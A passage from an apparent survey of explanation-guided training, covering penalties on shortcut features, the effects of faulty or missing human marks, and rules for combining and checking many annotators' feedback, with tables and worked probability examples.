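Here f is the model, x is the input, and m marks the irrelevant features with a 1, as A did in the earlier loss. ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication, so only the marked features change and the penalty includes only their gradients. ξ is a change no larger than ε, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The maximum means that the penalty uses the change that makes the gradient largest. In the example, with s = 0 and ε = 0.5, the old penalty would use a gradient of 0, while the new one would use a gradient close to 1.

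Finding the true maximum is impractical for a large network, so the researchers approximate it by trying random changes, searching step by step for a bad one, or calculating a limit that the gradient can't exceed. They call the method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons".

The table shows its results on five datasets. Each figure is the percentage accuracy on the group of examples where the model did worst, usually the group where relying on a shortcut gives the wrong answer. The last column shows the best result from the three versions of R4 for each dataset, which slightly overstates the method's performance.

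| Data | Shortcut | No feedback | Ross and colleagues' penalty | Best of the older methods | Best version of R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Planted grey square | 22.4 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 94.7 |
| Skin images | Planted coloured square | 48.4 | 68.3 | 70.8 | 78.1 |
| Film reviews | Planted name | 0.1 | 64.7 | 68.6 | 83.0 |
| Skin lesions | Coloured patches in the photographs | 51.7 | 63.0 | 70.9 | 78.2 |
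| Plant leaves | Background | 52.5 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 82.3 |

For the film reviews, the researchers put "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. Without feedback, the model relied on the name and got almost every review wrong in the group where it did worst. When the names were marked as irrelevant, even the older penalty fixed most of these errors. Results varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 20 points for the older penalty on both the film reviews and the plant leaves.

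These gains reflect changes in behaviour, since the shortcut no longer predicted the answer in the test data. They are also much larger than the gains from acting on explanations in the clothing experiment, but the baselines differ. A model that relies entirely on a planted shortcut has more room to improve, and Dembinsky and colleagues likewise found the clearest gains where the shortcut was most reliable.

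### Penalising only what the model uses

*Where Not to Learn*, by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), describes a different way to choose what to penalise. The method divides each picture into 50 regions and searches for a few that support the prediction. It scores a set of regions by adding the probability of the right answer when the model is given only those regions to one minus that probability when it is given only the rest of the picture. If a region alone gives a probability of 0.8 and the picture without it gives 0.3, the score is 0.8 + (1 − 0.3) = 1.5.

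The penalty applies only when one of the regions found in this way lies outside the area a person marked as relevant. It does not cover the rest of the background. The researchers apply it only once every ten training steps, and only to pictures the model already classifies correctly with more than 75% confidence. They describe human marks as weak and possibly incomplete guidance.

Incomplete feedback does less harm with this method than with suppressing everything outside the marked area, but it still does some. If an annotator outlines a bird's body and forgets its tail, the method has no effect while the model ignores the tail, but it penalizes the model for starting to use it.

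On ImageNet-S, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, the comparison with older methods again shows that explanation quality and accuracy can move in opposite directions. The figures below are for a vision transformer, a common type of image model. The last column shows how often the attribution landed on the outlined object.

| Training method | Accuracy | Attribution on the object |
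|---|---|---|
| No feedback on explanations | 79.1% | 87.0% |
| Penalty on input gradients (RRR) | 79.2% | 90.0% |
| Penalty on attribution outside the object (XIL) | 70.1% | 91.0% |
| Matching attribution to the object (MEGL) | 70.8% | 91.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 79.4% | 87.7% |

The two methods with the best-placed explanations lost more than eight points of accuracy. The new method kept its accuracy but hardly improved the explanations. On another dataset with a different model, the new method raised accuracy from 41.2% to 55.9%, but the older method of penalizing gradients reached 55.7%.

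Chen and colleagues also tested whether the outlines alone could account for the gains, without the penalty. They gave the same outlines to two methods that only altered the training pictures, one by removing backgrounds at random and the other by pasting objects onto new backgrounds. Across six combinations of data and model, the new method averaged 68.6% and came first in three, while the alternatives averaged 67.6% and 67.4%.

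This result may not contradict the clothing experiment, in which altering the pictures worked better than acting on explanations, because the two experiments used different penalties and tests. Chen and colleagues calculate their penalty by covering parts of the picture and measuring how the prediction changes, so their method also trains the model on altered pictures. The ImageNet-S test pictures were of the same kind as the training pictures, so higher accuracy doesn't show that the model had stopped using shortcuts. The researchers themselves say that attribution on the right object doesn't prove that the object caused the prediction.

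They also tried the method on a model that operates a phone by choosing where to tap. It tapped the right place in 89.2% of tests, compared with 84.6% after ordinary training and 87.7% after training that rewarded successful taps. Each figure comes from a single training run. All the reported rates are multiples of 1/65, so the test may have contained only 65 tasks. If so, the best and worst results differ by three taps.

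### Damaging the marks on purpose

Most of these experiments used accurate marks. Ghitu and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong marks, by distorting the marks on the digits and on the skin images with planted squares. The marks showed the model what to ignore, so they should have covered only the coloured or grey square.

| Distortion | What it does to the feedback | Effect on R4 |
|---|---|---|
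| Enlarge the mark | Covers the square and some of the real evidence (false marks) | The most harmful |
| Shift the mark slightly | Covers part of the square and some of its surroundings (missing and false marks) | Harmful, especially in the skin images |
| Move the mark far away | Covers none of the square and something else instead (missing and false marks) | Harmful, especially in the skin images |
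| Shrink the mark | Covers only part of the square (missing marks) | Very little |

An enlarged mark still covers the whole shortcut, so the harm must come from the other pixels it covers. The penalty discourages the model from using pixels that it needs to recognise the digit or the disease. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that people who collect such feedback should care more about its quality than its quantity.

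Shrinking the mark did surprisingly little damage, even though a network could in principle read the square's shade from any part the mark no longer covered. This is possibly because a few uncovered pixels give a weaker signal than the whole square, so training has less to gain from them.

The researchers also removed the marks from some of the images and left the marks on the others unchanged. On the digits, the version of R4 that calculates a limit for the gradient kept its accuracy until no marks were left. The accuracy of the older methods fell rapidly as marks became scarcer. At first sight, this suggests that the older methods need feedback on most of the training data.

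But the older methods also depended on weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that doesn't use the marks. As the researchers removed marks in the main comparison, they reduced weight decay in proportion. When they kept it constant, the accuracy of the methods that used it barely changed with fewer marks. Much of the decline in the main comparison may therefore have come from weaker weight decay.

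Ghitu and colleagues conclude that weight decay may account for much of the improvement in earlier studies of explanation-guided training, or at least that those studies could not have got their results without it. A method that seems robust to missing feedback may be making little use of the feedback it gets. Marks mattered somewhat more in the skin images, where most methods lost a little accuracy as marks became scarcer.

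### Which flaw does the most harm?

In these experiments, the most harmful feedback errors were those that made training suppress a sound feature. Whether a false mark or a missing mark does this depends on what the annotator was asked to mark.

In the tests with distorted marks, the marks showed what the model should ignore. A false mark therefore suppressed good evidence, while a missing one only left part of the shortcut unpenalised. When people instead mark what the model should use and training pushes down everything else, a missing mark suppresses good evidence, and a false one only leaves some bad evidence unpenalised. That fits the result in *What to Learn, and How*, where missing words did more harm than extra ones.

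Missing marks may also be more harmful than the results with the shrunken squares suggest. People who correct a chart often mention only one feature, so they are more likely to miss a whole shortcut than the edge of one. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite Li and colleagues, who found that a model with several shortcuts can rely more on the others when training suppresses only some. An annotator who objects to the director's name but not to "minutes" could make the classifier depend more on "minutes". The experiment with the squares could not test this, because each image contained only one planted shortcut.

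Nobody in these experiments deliberately gave a model wrong amounts of correction, so we can't fairly compare wrong amounts with missing or false marks. The distorted marks changed only where the feedback applied. The nearest evidence concerns the overall strength of a penalty, which developers choose. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy stayed stable when the main part of their penalty had a small or moderate weight but clearly fell when the weight was too large. In the clothing experiment, even a weak penalty moved the explanations, and strengthening it soon had little further effect on them. These results suggest that a moderate error in the overall strength may not matter much, but they don't show what happens when one feature is corrected too much and another too little.

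## When does combining many annotators help?

In their survey, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni advise developers to rely on feedback from a group rather than one person. In the film-review example, one annotator might object to the director's name and another to "minutes", so together they would find both shortcuts. But only one of them objected to each shortcut, so the developers need a rule for combining the feedback, and the choice of rule can matter more than the number of people. They can keep everything that anyone flagged (a union), keep only what more than half of the group flagged (a majority vote), or take an average if people give numbers.

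### Counting flags

Suppose five annotators look at the same explanation without consulting each other. Each has a 60% chance of flagging an obvious shortcut, a 10% chance of flagging a subtle one, and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a sound feature. If p is the chance that one person flags a feature, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. The chance that at least three do is

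$$10p^3(1-p)^2+5p^4(1-p)+p^5$$

| Rule | Obvious shortcut | Subtle shortcut | Sound feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator alone | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| At least one of five (union) | 99% | 41% | 41% |
| At least two of five | 91% | 8% | 8% |
| At least three of five (majority) | 68% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

If the model uses two obvious shortcuts, three subtle ones and 20 sound features, one annotator will flag 1.5 shortcuts and 2 sound features on average. The union of five annotators' flags contains 3.2 shortcuts, but also 8.2 sound features. A majority vote flags only 0.2 sound features and 1.4 shortcuts, so it removes most false flags but is slightly less complete than one annotator's feedback.

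A majority vote among annotators is safer when their marks show what the model should ignore, because false marks then do more harm than missing ones. When the marks show what the model should use, missing marks do more harm, so a union of all the annotators' marks is safer.

The threshold also doesn't have to be half the annotators. In this example, acting on every feature with at least two flags catches 2.1 shortcuts and wrongly includes 1.6 sound features, both better than with one annotator. Developers could also ask someone else to review features with a single flag.

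Adding annotators makes each rule for combining their answers more extreme. With 25 annotators, flagging every feature that anyone flags (a union) would wrongly flag 93% of the sound ones. A majority vote would catch 85% of the obvious shortcuts and almost none of the subtle ones. As the group grows, a majority vote gets closer to flagging exactly the features that more than half of all such annotators would flag.

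In this example, people flag the subtle shortcuts and the sound features equally often, so no method of counting flags can tell them apart. Developers would need more information, such as why each annotator flagged a feature.

The calculation also assumes that people make mistakes independently, which is optimistic. If the chart leaves out a shortcut, all five annotators will miss it, and taking the union of their answers won't help. If most people misread a word, voting makes the error more likely. For example, Qu and colleagues found that "problems" predicted positive reviews. If 70% of people would say that such a word counts against a product, a majority of five will say so 84% of the time.

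### Averaging amounts

When people say how much a feature should count, averaging their answers cancels some of their errors. Suppose each answer equals the right amount plus a bias b that everyone shares, plus a personal error with variance σ². If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of k answers is

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2+k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]=\sigma^2\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right]$$

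Adding the square of the bias gives the mean squared error of the average:

$$\text{MSE}=b^2+\sigma^2\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right]$$

Only the last part shrinks as more people join. The table uses b = 0.2 and σ = 1.

| Number of annotators | Error if ρ = 0.3 | Error if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| No limit | 0.34 | 0.04 |

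When annotators' errors have a correlation of 0.3, combining five annotators cuts the error by more than half, but no number of annotators can bring it below 0.34. Five annotators with uncorrelated errors are more accurate together than a thousand with errors correlated at 0.3.

Annotators can make the same errors because they have similar backgrounds, read the same instructions or see the same display. In Daee and colleagues' study, for instance, people who saw the model's estimates gave answers closer to those estimates. Developers may therefore gain more from recruiting different kinds of people or varying the display than from adding more people of the same kind.

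These values of b, σ and ρ are only illustrative, and researchers would need to know the right weights to measure them. But shared error seems to be a real problem, since Cheng and Bernstein's workers ranked features badly even in groups of ten.

Averaging directions instead of amounts can show that four of five people think a feature should count less, but not how far to move its weight.

### Union and majority on real marks

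In *XCrowd*, Smirnova, Yang and Cudre-Mauroux (2024) asked a crowd what a model ought to know to identify how two people, places or organisations in a sentence are related. For example, given "The twins, Fred and George, are Percy's younger brothers", a model should recognise that Fred and Percy are siblings. Workers decided whether a sentence expressed the relation and, if it did, highlighted the words that showed it. The researchers then compared these words with explanations of the model's predictions from LIME and a similar method, SHAP, to find which important words the model had missed and which unimportant ones it had used.

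Three people marked words in each sentence. In the larger of two datasets, at least one person marked 32,110 words, and all three marked 17,841 of them (56%). In the smaller one, at least one person marked 2,486 words, and all three marked 1,655 of them (67%). Keeping only the words all three marked would have discarded 44% of the marked words in the larger dataset and 33% in the smaller one.

However, Smirnova and colleagues found very similar results with a union and a majority vote, and slightly better ones with the majority. One likely explanation is that people often disagreed about where a reason begins and ends, with some highlighting a whole phrase where others highlighted one word. The test was also lenient, because the researchers set the cut-off for an important word in each sentence at the level that best matched the human marks, so the cut-off could adjust to a longer or shorter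 set.

The annotators were also carefully chosen. They had to pass an English test, be in the platform's top 10%, complete training tasks and keep scoring above 60% on hidden test questions. They probably agreed more than an ordinary crowd would, so the rule had fewer disagreements to resolve. An expert marked 85 of the tasks, and the combined marks matched the expert's well (F1 of 0.85 and 0.92 on the two datasets). The paper doesn't report F1 for single workers, so we can't tell whether combining improved the match.

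When a model was wrong, its explanation usually contained more words that the crowd had not marked. For one model, the share of its important words that people had also marked fell from 95% for correct predictions to 46% for wrong ones. But this difference helped only modestly in predicting errors on new sentences. For the model SpanBERT, a simple error predictor reached an F1 of 0.47 with information from the explanations and 0.42 without it.

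*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) suggests that the choice of combining rule can matter more in other tasks. It used HateXplain, a hate speech dataset in which several people marked words in each post. One version kept every word that anyone had marked, and the other kept only the words that everyone had marked. The model benefited from the words that only some people had marked. This fits the idea that missing marks do more harm than false ones when the marks show which words support the label.

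The paper concludes that several annotators are better than a single one who might mark too little, but its experiment compared two ways of combining annotators, so the conclusion about a single annotator is an inference. *CAVES* (2022), a dataset of tweets about concerns over COVID vaccines, also uses a union. The researchers chose it after reading about 100 tweets and deciding that a stricter rule lost too much information. They did not train models on both versions to make the choice.

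Papers define "majority" differently. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* requires only half of the people who marked anything in a post, so if two people did, one mark is enough and the result is the union of their marks. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) requires more than half, so both people would have to agree. Anyone reusing such data needs to know the threshold and how many people marked each example.

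### Asking everyone about everything

A majority vote tends to miss subtle shortcuts, partly because annotators flag only the features they notice. Anyone who overlooks a feature in effect votes to keep it. Developers can avoid this by asking every annotator about every feature.

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) combined crowdworkers' judgments about text classifiers. Each classifier had 30 internal pattern detectors, which the paper calls features, each responding to certain short phrases. A word cloud showed each detector's phrases, with the strongest in the largest type. Ten crowdworkers looked at each cloud and said which class it suggested, if any. The researchers then switched off the detectors that people judged irrelevant or that the model was using for the wrong class, and retrained the last layer of the network.

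In a first experiment, workers rated how well each detector suited the class the model used it for, on a scale from -2 to 2. The researchers averaged the ten ratings for each detector and used the averages to sort the detectors into three groups of ten. For restaurant reviews, switching off the lowest-rated group raised the average F1 from 0.732 to 0.743, while switching off the highest-rated group lowered it to 0.676. For product categories, switching off the lowest-rated group lowered F1 from 0.829 to 0.821, so even those detectors were slightly useful. The averages therefore ranked the detectors sensibly, though the paper doesn't report how well one worker's ratings would have done.

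Another experiment used majority votes to reduce gender bias in two classifiers, one for telling surgeons from nurses by their biographies and one for recognising abusive posts. A detector stayed enabled only if the majority vote matched the class the model used it to predict. Workers had firm instructions not to treat gendered words as evidence for either class.

The table shows two measures of bias, and lower is better for both. Each adds up how far the classifier's error rates on texts mentioning men and on texts mentioning women differ from its overall rate.

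| Classifier | Who chose | Detectors switched off | False-positive bias | False-negative bias | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | Nobody | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| | Majority of ten | 11.3 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| | One person, stricter rule | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive posts | Nobody | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| | Majority of ten | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
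| | One person, stricter rule | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

The majority vote made the occupation classifier much less biased, but it increased the false-positive bias of the abuse classifier. In both tasks, some detectors responded to phrases that combined gender with a sound reason for the prediction, such as "his surgical expertise". For the occupation classifier, most workers said that such phrases were relevant to the occupation, so those detectors stayed on.

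Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then asked one annotator to switch off every detector whose main phrases contained a gendered word. This reduced both kinds of bias in both classifiers, but lowered the abuse classifier's F1 by four points. The researchers wrote this stricter rule after seeing what the crowd had left in place, and ten people using it might have done just as well as one. The result shows that a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make, and that clearer instructions may help where extra people would not.

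The strongest result for group feedback comes from a third experiment. A classifier had learned to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism partly by the names of people who wrote in the newsgroups. About 14 of its 30 detectors were switched off based on the crowd's votes. F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on posts of the same kind, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects, where the names didn't help. The feedback had therefore changed the model's behaviour as well as its explanation. A classifier for clothing reviews had fewer obvious shortcuts, and switching off six of its detectors brought a smaller improvement on other kinds of review.

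Asking ten workers about each of 30 detectors takes 300 answers per model, and the basic version of BERT, a widely used language model, has 768 such features. For models like BERT, the researchers suggest switching off larger parts instead of individual features. They also note that one detector can respond to both useful and harmful patterns, in which case any vote to keep it or switch it off will be partly wrong.

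### What happens to disagreement

Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) used optional flags instead in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, a study of football. They wanted a model to withhold any prediction it could not explain well. To learn what people consider a poor explanation, they recruited 175 participants who watched and played football. Each participant looked at 30 shots, and five people judged each of the 1,050 predictions.

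The model estimated the chance of a goal from five features, such as the distance to the goal and the position of the goalkeeper. Arrows showed how each feature had changed the estimate. Participants rated their agreement with the prediction and with the explanation from 1 to 5, and could then select any features they thought the model had used wrongly.

The researchers averaged the ratings and called an explanation poor if the average was below 3. They counted a feature as wrong if most annotators had selected it. Annotators identified an average of 1.8 wrong features in the poor explanations and 0.7 in the others. In most cases, they left more than one feature unflagged. This doesn't show how many wrong features they missed, because nobody knew which features were really wrong.

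Before training, the researchers removed participants who failed attention checks, gave every explanation the same rating or never selected a feature, which left 149 people. They also deleted every explanation whose ratings had a standard deviation above 1.25. After all the filters, 718 of the 1,050 explanations remained.

The last filter removed disputed cases because an average can hide strong disagreement. Ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 average 3, as do five ratings of 3, but only the second set shows that people found the explanation mediocre. Removing disputed cases gives cleaner training data, but the results then apply only to explanations on which people more or less agree. A model in use will also produce explanations on which they disagree.

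Given one good explanation and one poor one, a program trained on the combined judgements would score the good one higher about 64% of the time, compared with 53% for the best alternative and 50% for chance. Stradiotti and colleagues did not train a version on ratings from one person per explanation, so their study does not test whether many annotators were needed.

### More people or more examples?

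Every extra opinion on one example costs as much as a first opinion on another. Oikarinen and colleagues measured this trade-off in a related task, scoring short descriptions of what a single unit in an image model responds to. To score the description "lizard", for example, they paid crowdworkers to say which pictures contained a lizard. These workers supplied facts for a test rather than correcting the model's reasons.

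In a trial with five units, nine workers labelled each of 300 pictures, and about 13% of their answers were wrong. The researchers then drew random subsets of the answers to see how accurate the scores would have been with fewer workers or pictures. For most budgets, two workers per picture gave the best result, and one worker was enough when the researchers added predictions from an automatic image model.

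If errors are independent, a majority vote among three workers cuts a 13% error rate to about 5%. But the same budget then covers only a third as many pictures. Beyond one or two opinions per picture, the loss from having fewer pictures outweighed the gain in accuracy.

The researchers also compared ways of combining the answers. Averages and majority votes ignore how common the thing in question is. Their alternative uses Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is

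$$\frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})}=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{a-n}$$

Here β is the probability, before anyone answers, that the picture contains the thing, η is the workers' error rate, and a and n are the numbers of workers who say yes and no. If only 1% of pictures contain a lizard and workers are wrong 13% of the time, the probability of a lizard is only 31% when two out of two workers say yes, and 75% when three out of three do. A majority vote would treat a lizard as certain in both cases.

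When β was 1% for every picture, this method did about as well as a majority vote. When β came from the image model's prediction for each picture, the method reached the same accuracy at about a fifth of the cost. Most of the benefit therefore came from adding the image model as a source of information, rather than from a better way of counting votes.

The same reasoning applies to flags on features. In the example with five annotators, each annotator is six times as likely to flag an obvious shortcut as a sound feature (0.6 / 0.1), and less than half as likely to leave it unflagged (0.4 / 0.9). If every feature is either sound or an obvious shortcut, and there are ten sound features for every shortcut, a feature with two flags has a 24% chance of being a shortcut, and one with three flags has an 81% chance. Flags don't help distinguish subtle shortcuts from sound features, since people flag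 both equally often.

The advice to use one or two people per example may carry over to explanation feedback, because a shortcut usually turns up in many examples. If ten people each correct a different film review and the director's name appears in all of them, any of the ten can object to it. But developers must then combine feedback across reviews, and a word such as "minutes" can be a fair reason in one review and a poor one in another. Questions about a model's reasons also often lack a right answer that most people can see, unlike the question of whether a picture contains a lizard.

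The table shows how far each study tested the advice to prefer a group.

| Study | People per item | Ways of combining | Comparison with one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oikarinen and colleagues | Up to 9 | Average, majority, Bayes' rule | Yes, for facts about pictures |
| Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues | 10 | Average, majority | Only with a person who followed a different rule |
| Stradiotti and colleagues | 5 | Average, majority | No |
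| Smirnova and colleagues | 3 | Union, majority | No |
| *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* | Several | Union, unanimous marks | No |

The 2022 fairness study is the closest thing to a direct test of combining explanation feedback. Combining everyone's weight changes made the model fairer, although some individuals' changes made it less fair. Combining therefore protected the model from the worst individual feedback, but the group didn't necessarily do better than a typical member.

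### When the minority has a point

The cases so far had a right answer, since each feature was either sound or a shortcut. People can also disagree about a model's reasons without anyone being mistaken. Participants in the income study, for example, disagreed about whether it was fair for a model to use a person's gender, and more data cannot resolve that disagreement.

Suppose 60% of people would allow a model to use gender and 40% would forbid it. A majority vote of five people chosen at random will allow it 68% of the time and forbid it 32%, so the result depends heavily on who is asked. A vote of thousands would give a stable answer, but the views of the 40% would then have no effect. Averaging isn't obviously better, because if the majority would leave the model's weight on gender at 0.5 and the minority would set it to zero, the average is 0.3, which neither group chose.

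A minority may also know something that the majority doesn't. Wang and Culotta's example of toxic comments involved words for ethnic groups. Members of such a group may recognise a friendly, ordinary use of a word that other annotators take for an insult. If one annotator in five belongs to the group, a majority vote will discard that knowledge. The filter in the football study would often delete such an example, because it relies on the standard deviation, which doesn't measure whether an outlying rating reflects carelessness or expertise.

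One option is to keep the whole distribution of answers instead of reducing it to a single verdict. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* suggests that disagreement about a word may help show how informative the word is. Developers could use this disagreement in training by entering the share of people who objected to a feature, instead of a 1 or a 0, in the table A of the "Right for the Right Reasons" loss. Because the loss squares each entry, a feature to which 40% of people object would receive only 16% of the full penalty. To give it 40%, developers would have to enter the square root of 0.4, about 0.63.

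A softer penalty is still a compromise that may satisfy no one. The more important benefit of keeping every answer is that developers can see which features people dispute and apply a different rule later. They can't do either if the dataset contains only the majority's marks.

Developers can also combine answers separately for each group, such as doctors and patients or lenders and loan applicants, to see whether the groups disagree. But smaller groups give noisier averages. In the earlier example, splitting five people into groups of two and three raises the error from 0.48 to 0.69 for the smaller group. People within a group may also disagree.

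In some cases, separate groups can have separate models. Each user of a mail program can have a filter that follows their own corrections, so there is no feedback to combine. But a bank that uses one model for all applicants has to decide whether that model may use gender. It can decide this openly before collecting feedback, as the researchers did when they told workers to disregard gendered words, and then ask annotators only to identify where the model breaks the rule.

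The bank could also replace the single question most interfaces ask with two: whether a feature predicts the outcome, and whether the model should be allowed to use it. Averaging may improve the answers about prediction, and data can correct them. Counting the answers about whether the model should use the feature shows how many people hold each view, but not which view is right.

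## What do checking and editing add before the model is updated?

Counting flags can't separate a subtle shortcut from a sound feature if annotators flag both equally often. A second look might do so, because someone who passed over "minutes" in a list of words may still recognise it as a shortcut once another person points it out. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni advise developers to let people verify and modify feedback before it changes the model. That could mean any of four checks:

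- **Self-review:** annotators look again at their own feedback and withdraw what they no longer believe.
- **Judging:** other people accept or reject each piece of feedback.
- **Editing:** other people can also rewrite it.
- **Preview:** the system shows what the update does to its predictions, and the annotator keeps it or takes it back.

These checks catch different faults. Self-review catches slips, such as a click on the wrong word, but an annotator who thinks "minutes" is a fair reason will probably still think so a month later. A judge can reject a mistaken objection to "dull" but can't add the missing objection to "minutes", whereas an editor can do both. A preview might show that a review containing "minutes" twice is still misclassified, which could prompt the annotator to look for another cause.

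The choice also depends on when people give the feedback. Before release, developers can pass it from one person to another. For systems already in use, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe a routine that processes each user's feedback and updates the model automatically, so a preview may be the only suitable check.

### Judging one's own reasons and other people's

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied self-review and judging together. Their annotators gave reasons for their own answers instead of correcting a model's. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Three master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author labelled 500 items from a collection in which earlier annotators had often disagreed. They could give an item more than one label, and wrote one sentence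 to justify each.

At least a month later, the same four people saw all 1,933 reasons again, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had chosen it no longer accepted their own reason. If at least one of them still did, the researchers treated the label as a legitimate reading, even when others had chosen a different one.

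One text said that the price of newspaper inserts "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and annotators had to judge the statement that inserts can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered "neutral" because the text gives no maximum, and everyone accepted that reason on the second look. Another had answered "contradiction" because the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. This annotator later rejected that reason, but two of the other three accepted it, so self-review removed a label that a majority of peers would have kept.

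| | Reasons kept | Different labels per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Accepted by the person who wrote them | 1,712 (89%) | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by at least two of the other three | 1,601 (83%) | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce.

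By the researchers' definition, 129 of the 878 different labels (15%) were errors. After annotators reviewed their own labels, the items still averaged 1.5 labels each, so much of the original disagreement remained. A majority vote on the first round would have discarded much of this disagreement along with the errors.

The rise in agreement is weak evidence that the labels improved, because peer judging deletes the labels that most peers reject, and what remains is bound to be more uniform whether or not the peers were right. Authors and peers also objected to different things. For "neutral" labels, peers rejected 92 reasons that their authors still accepted, while authors withdrew only 61 of their own.

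This test also involved more than self-review, because annotators saw everyone's reasons for an item side by side. A person who withdrew a label may have noticed a mistake or may have deferred to the others, which can happen even with the names hidden.

### Finding the errors

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested how well other sources of information could identify the errors. They used each source to rank the 878 labels from most to least suspicious, and scored the ranking by average precision, which is 100 if every error ranks above every sound label.

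| What ranked the labels | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 14.7 | 15 |
| A small model's confidence in each label during training | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-4, a language model from 2023 | 31.3 | 46 |
| How many of 100 crowdworkers chose the label | 32.5 | 35 |
| How many of the four annotators chose the label | 40.8 | 42 |
| Peers' approvals, averaged over the reasons for a label | 42.2 | 46 |
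| Peers' approvals, added up | 46.5 | 47 |

The researchers conclude that a few trained annotators find errors more reliably than a large crowd. Part of that advantage comes from their definition, under which a label counts as an error only if all its authors withdraw their reasons for it. If people withdrew 11% of their reasons at random, a label with one author would be an error 11% of the time and a label with four authors almost never. The number of authors would then predict errors even if popular labels were no more correct than others. Summed approvals also benefit from this definition, since labels with more reasons can collect more approvals. Averaged approvals don't, and they still predict errors better than the hundred crowdworkers, so the conclusion probably holds in a weaker form.

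Even with the best ranking by human judgement, an author still defended 53 of the 100 most suspicious labels. Deleting all 100 automatically would have removed more legitimate readings than errors, so this ranking is better used to decide which labels to send back to people.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the two rounds in the same data to estimate how difficult each item is and how the annotators consistently differ. Developers could use these estimates to decide what to recheck. If an item is hard for everyone, asking the same person again may only produce another guess, but a careless annotator's work on easy items should improve when rechecked.

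Weber-Genzel and colleagues trained a small model on the unchecked labels to help find errors, but they did not train one on the checked labels to see whether it performed better.

### Judging or editing

Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations and found that only a small minority had a second group of people check what the first had written. In the usual form of checking, which they call "collect and judge", other crowdworkers rate each explanation, and the researchers drop the bad ones or publish the ratings. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend "collect and edit", in which the second group also rewrites weak explanations.

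Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that editing controls quality and mixes several people's habits into each explanation, so a model is less likely to learn one worker's phrasing. The nearest evidence comes from a related task, in which Bowman and colleagues had people write statements for the same kind of inference problem as in the VariErr study. People who edited existing statements left fewer accidental clues to the label than people who wrote from scratch. Wiegreffe and Marasović expect a similar benefit for explanations but didn't test it.

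Automatic checks are cheaper and cruder. e-SNLI, which introduced a dataset of explanations for paired sentences, used 56 templates to find uninformative explanations, discarded the matches and collected replacements. The finished dataset still largely follows 28 templates, such as "X is another form of Y". Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that a sentence like this can be a good explanation. A filter that checks only the form of a sentence can't distinguish those cases from uninformative ones.

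*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) introduced CoS-E, a dataset in which crowdworkers explained the answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The paper reports that many explanations were still noisy after quality checks, but good enough to train a language model. In a later version, according to Wiegreffe and Marasović, the sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" is the explanation for 529 different questions, nearly 5% of the total. One worker probably pasted it in repeatedly.

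Critics also cite low word overlap between explanations, which is weaker evidence because two good explanations can use different words. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023) describes how Narang and colleagues wrote new explanations for some of the questions and found that the wording hardly overlapped with the originals. In e-SNLI, the wording of different annotators' explanations hardly overlapped either.

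Judging would have caught the sentence about rivers but left 529 questions without an explanation. An editor would have found nothing in that sentence worth keeping. Another team, Aggarwal and colleagues, published a replacement for CoS-E called ECQA in 2021. According to *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, they collected a sentence about every candidate answer and combined these into one explanation per question. People preferred the results to CoS-E's, and *ACORN* (2024) calls CoS-E "notoriously uninformative to humans" and treats ECQA as the improved version.

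ECQA seems to have replaced CoS-E's explanations rather than edited them. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) reports that ECQA kept CoS-E's questions and answers but gathered new explanations, which also had to cover why each wrong answer was wrong. CoS-E had not required this. Better instructions could account for the whole improvement over CoS-E, so we can learn little from this case about what editing adds to a first draft.

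The repair also introduced a flaw. Every ECQA explanation begins with the correct answer and then goes through the wrong ones, so a model that reads the explanation can find the answer by picking the option that comes first, without following the reasoning. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* suggests shuffling the sentences. Someone who checked one explanation at a time would probably miss this flaw, because the pattern only shows across many of them.

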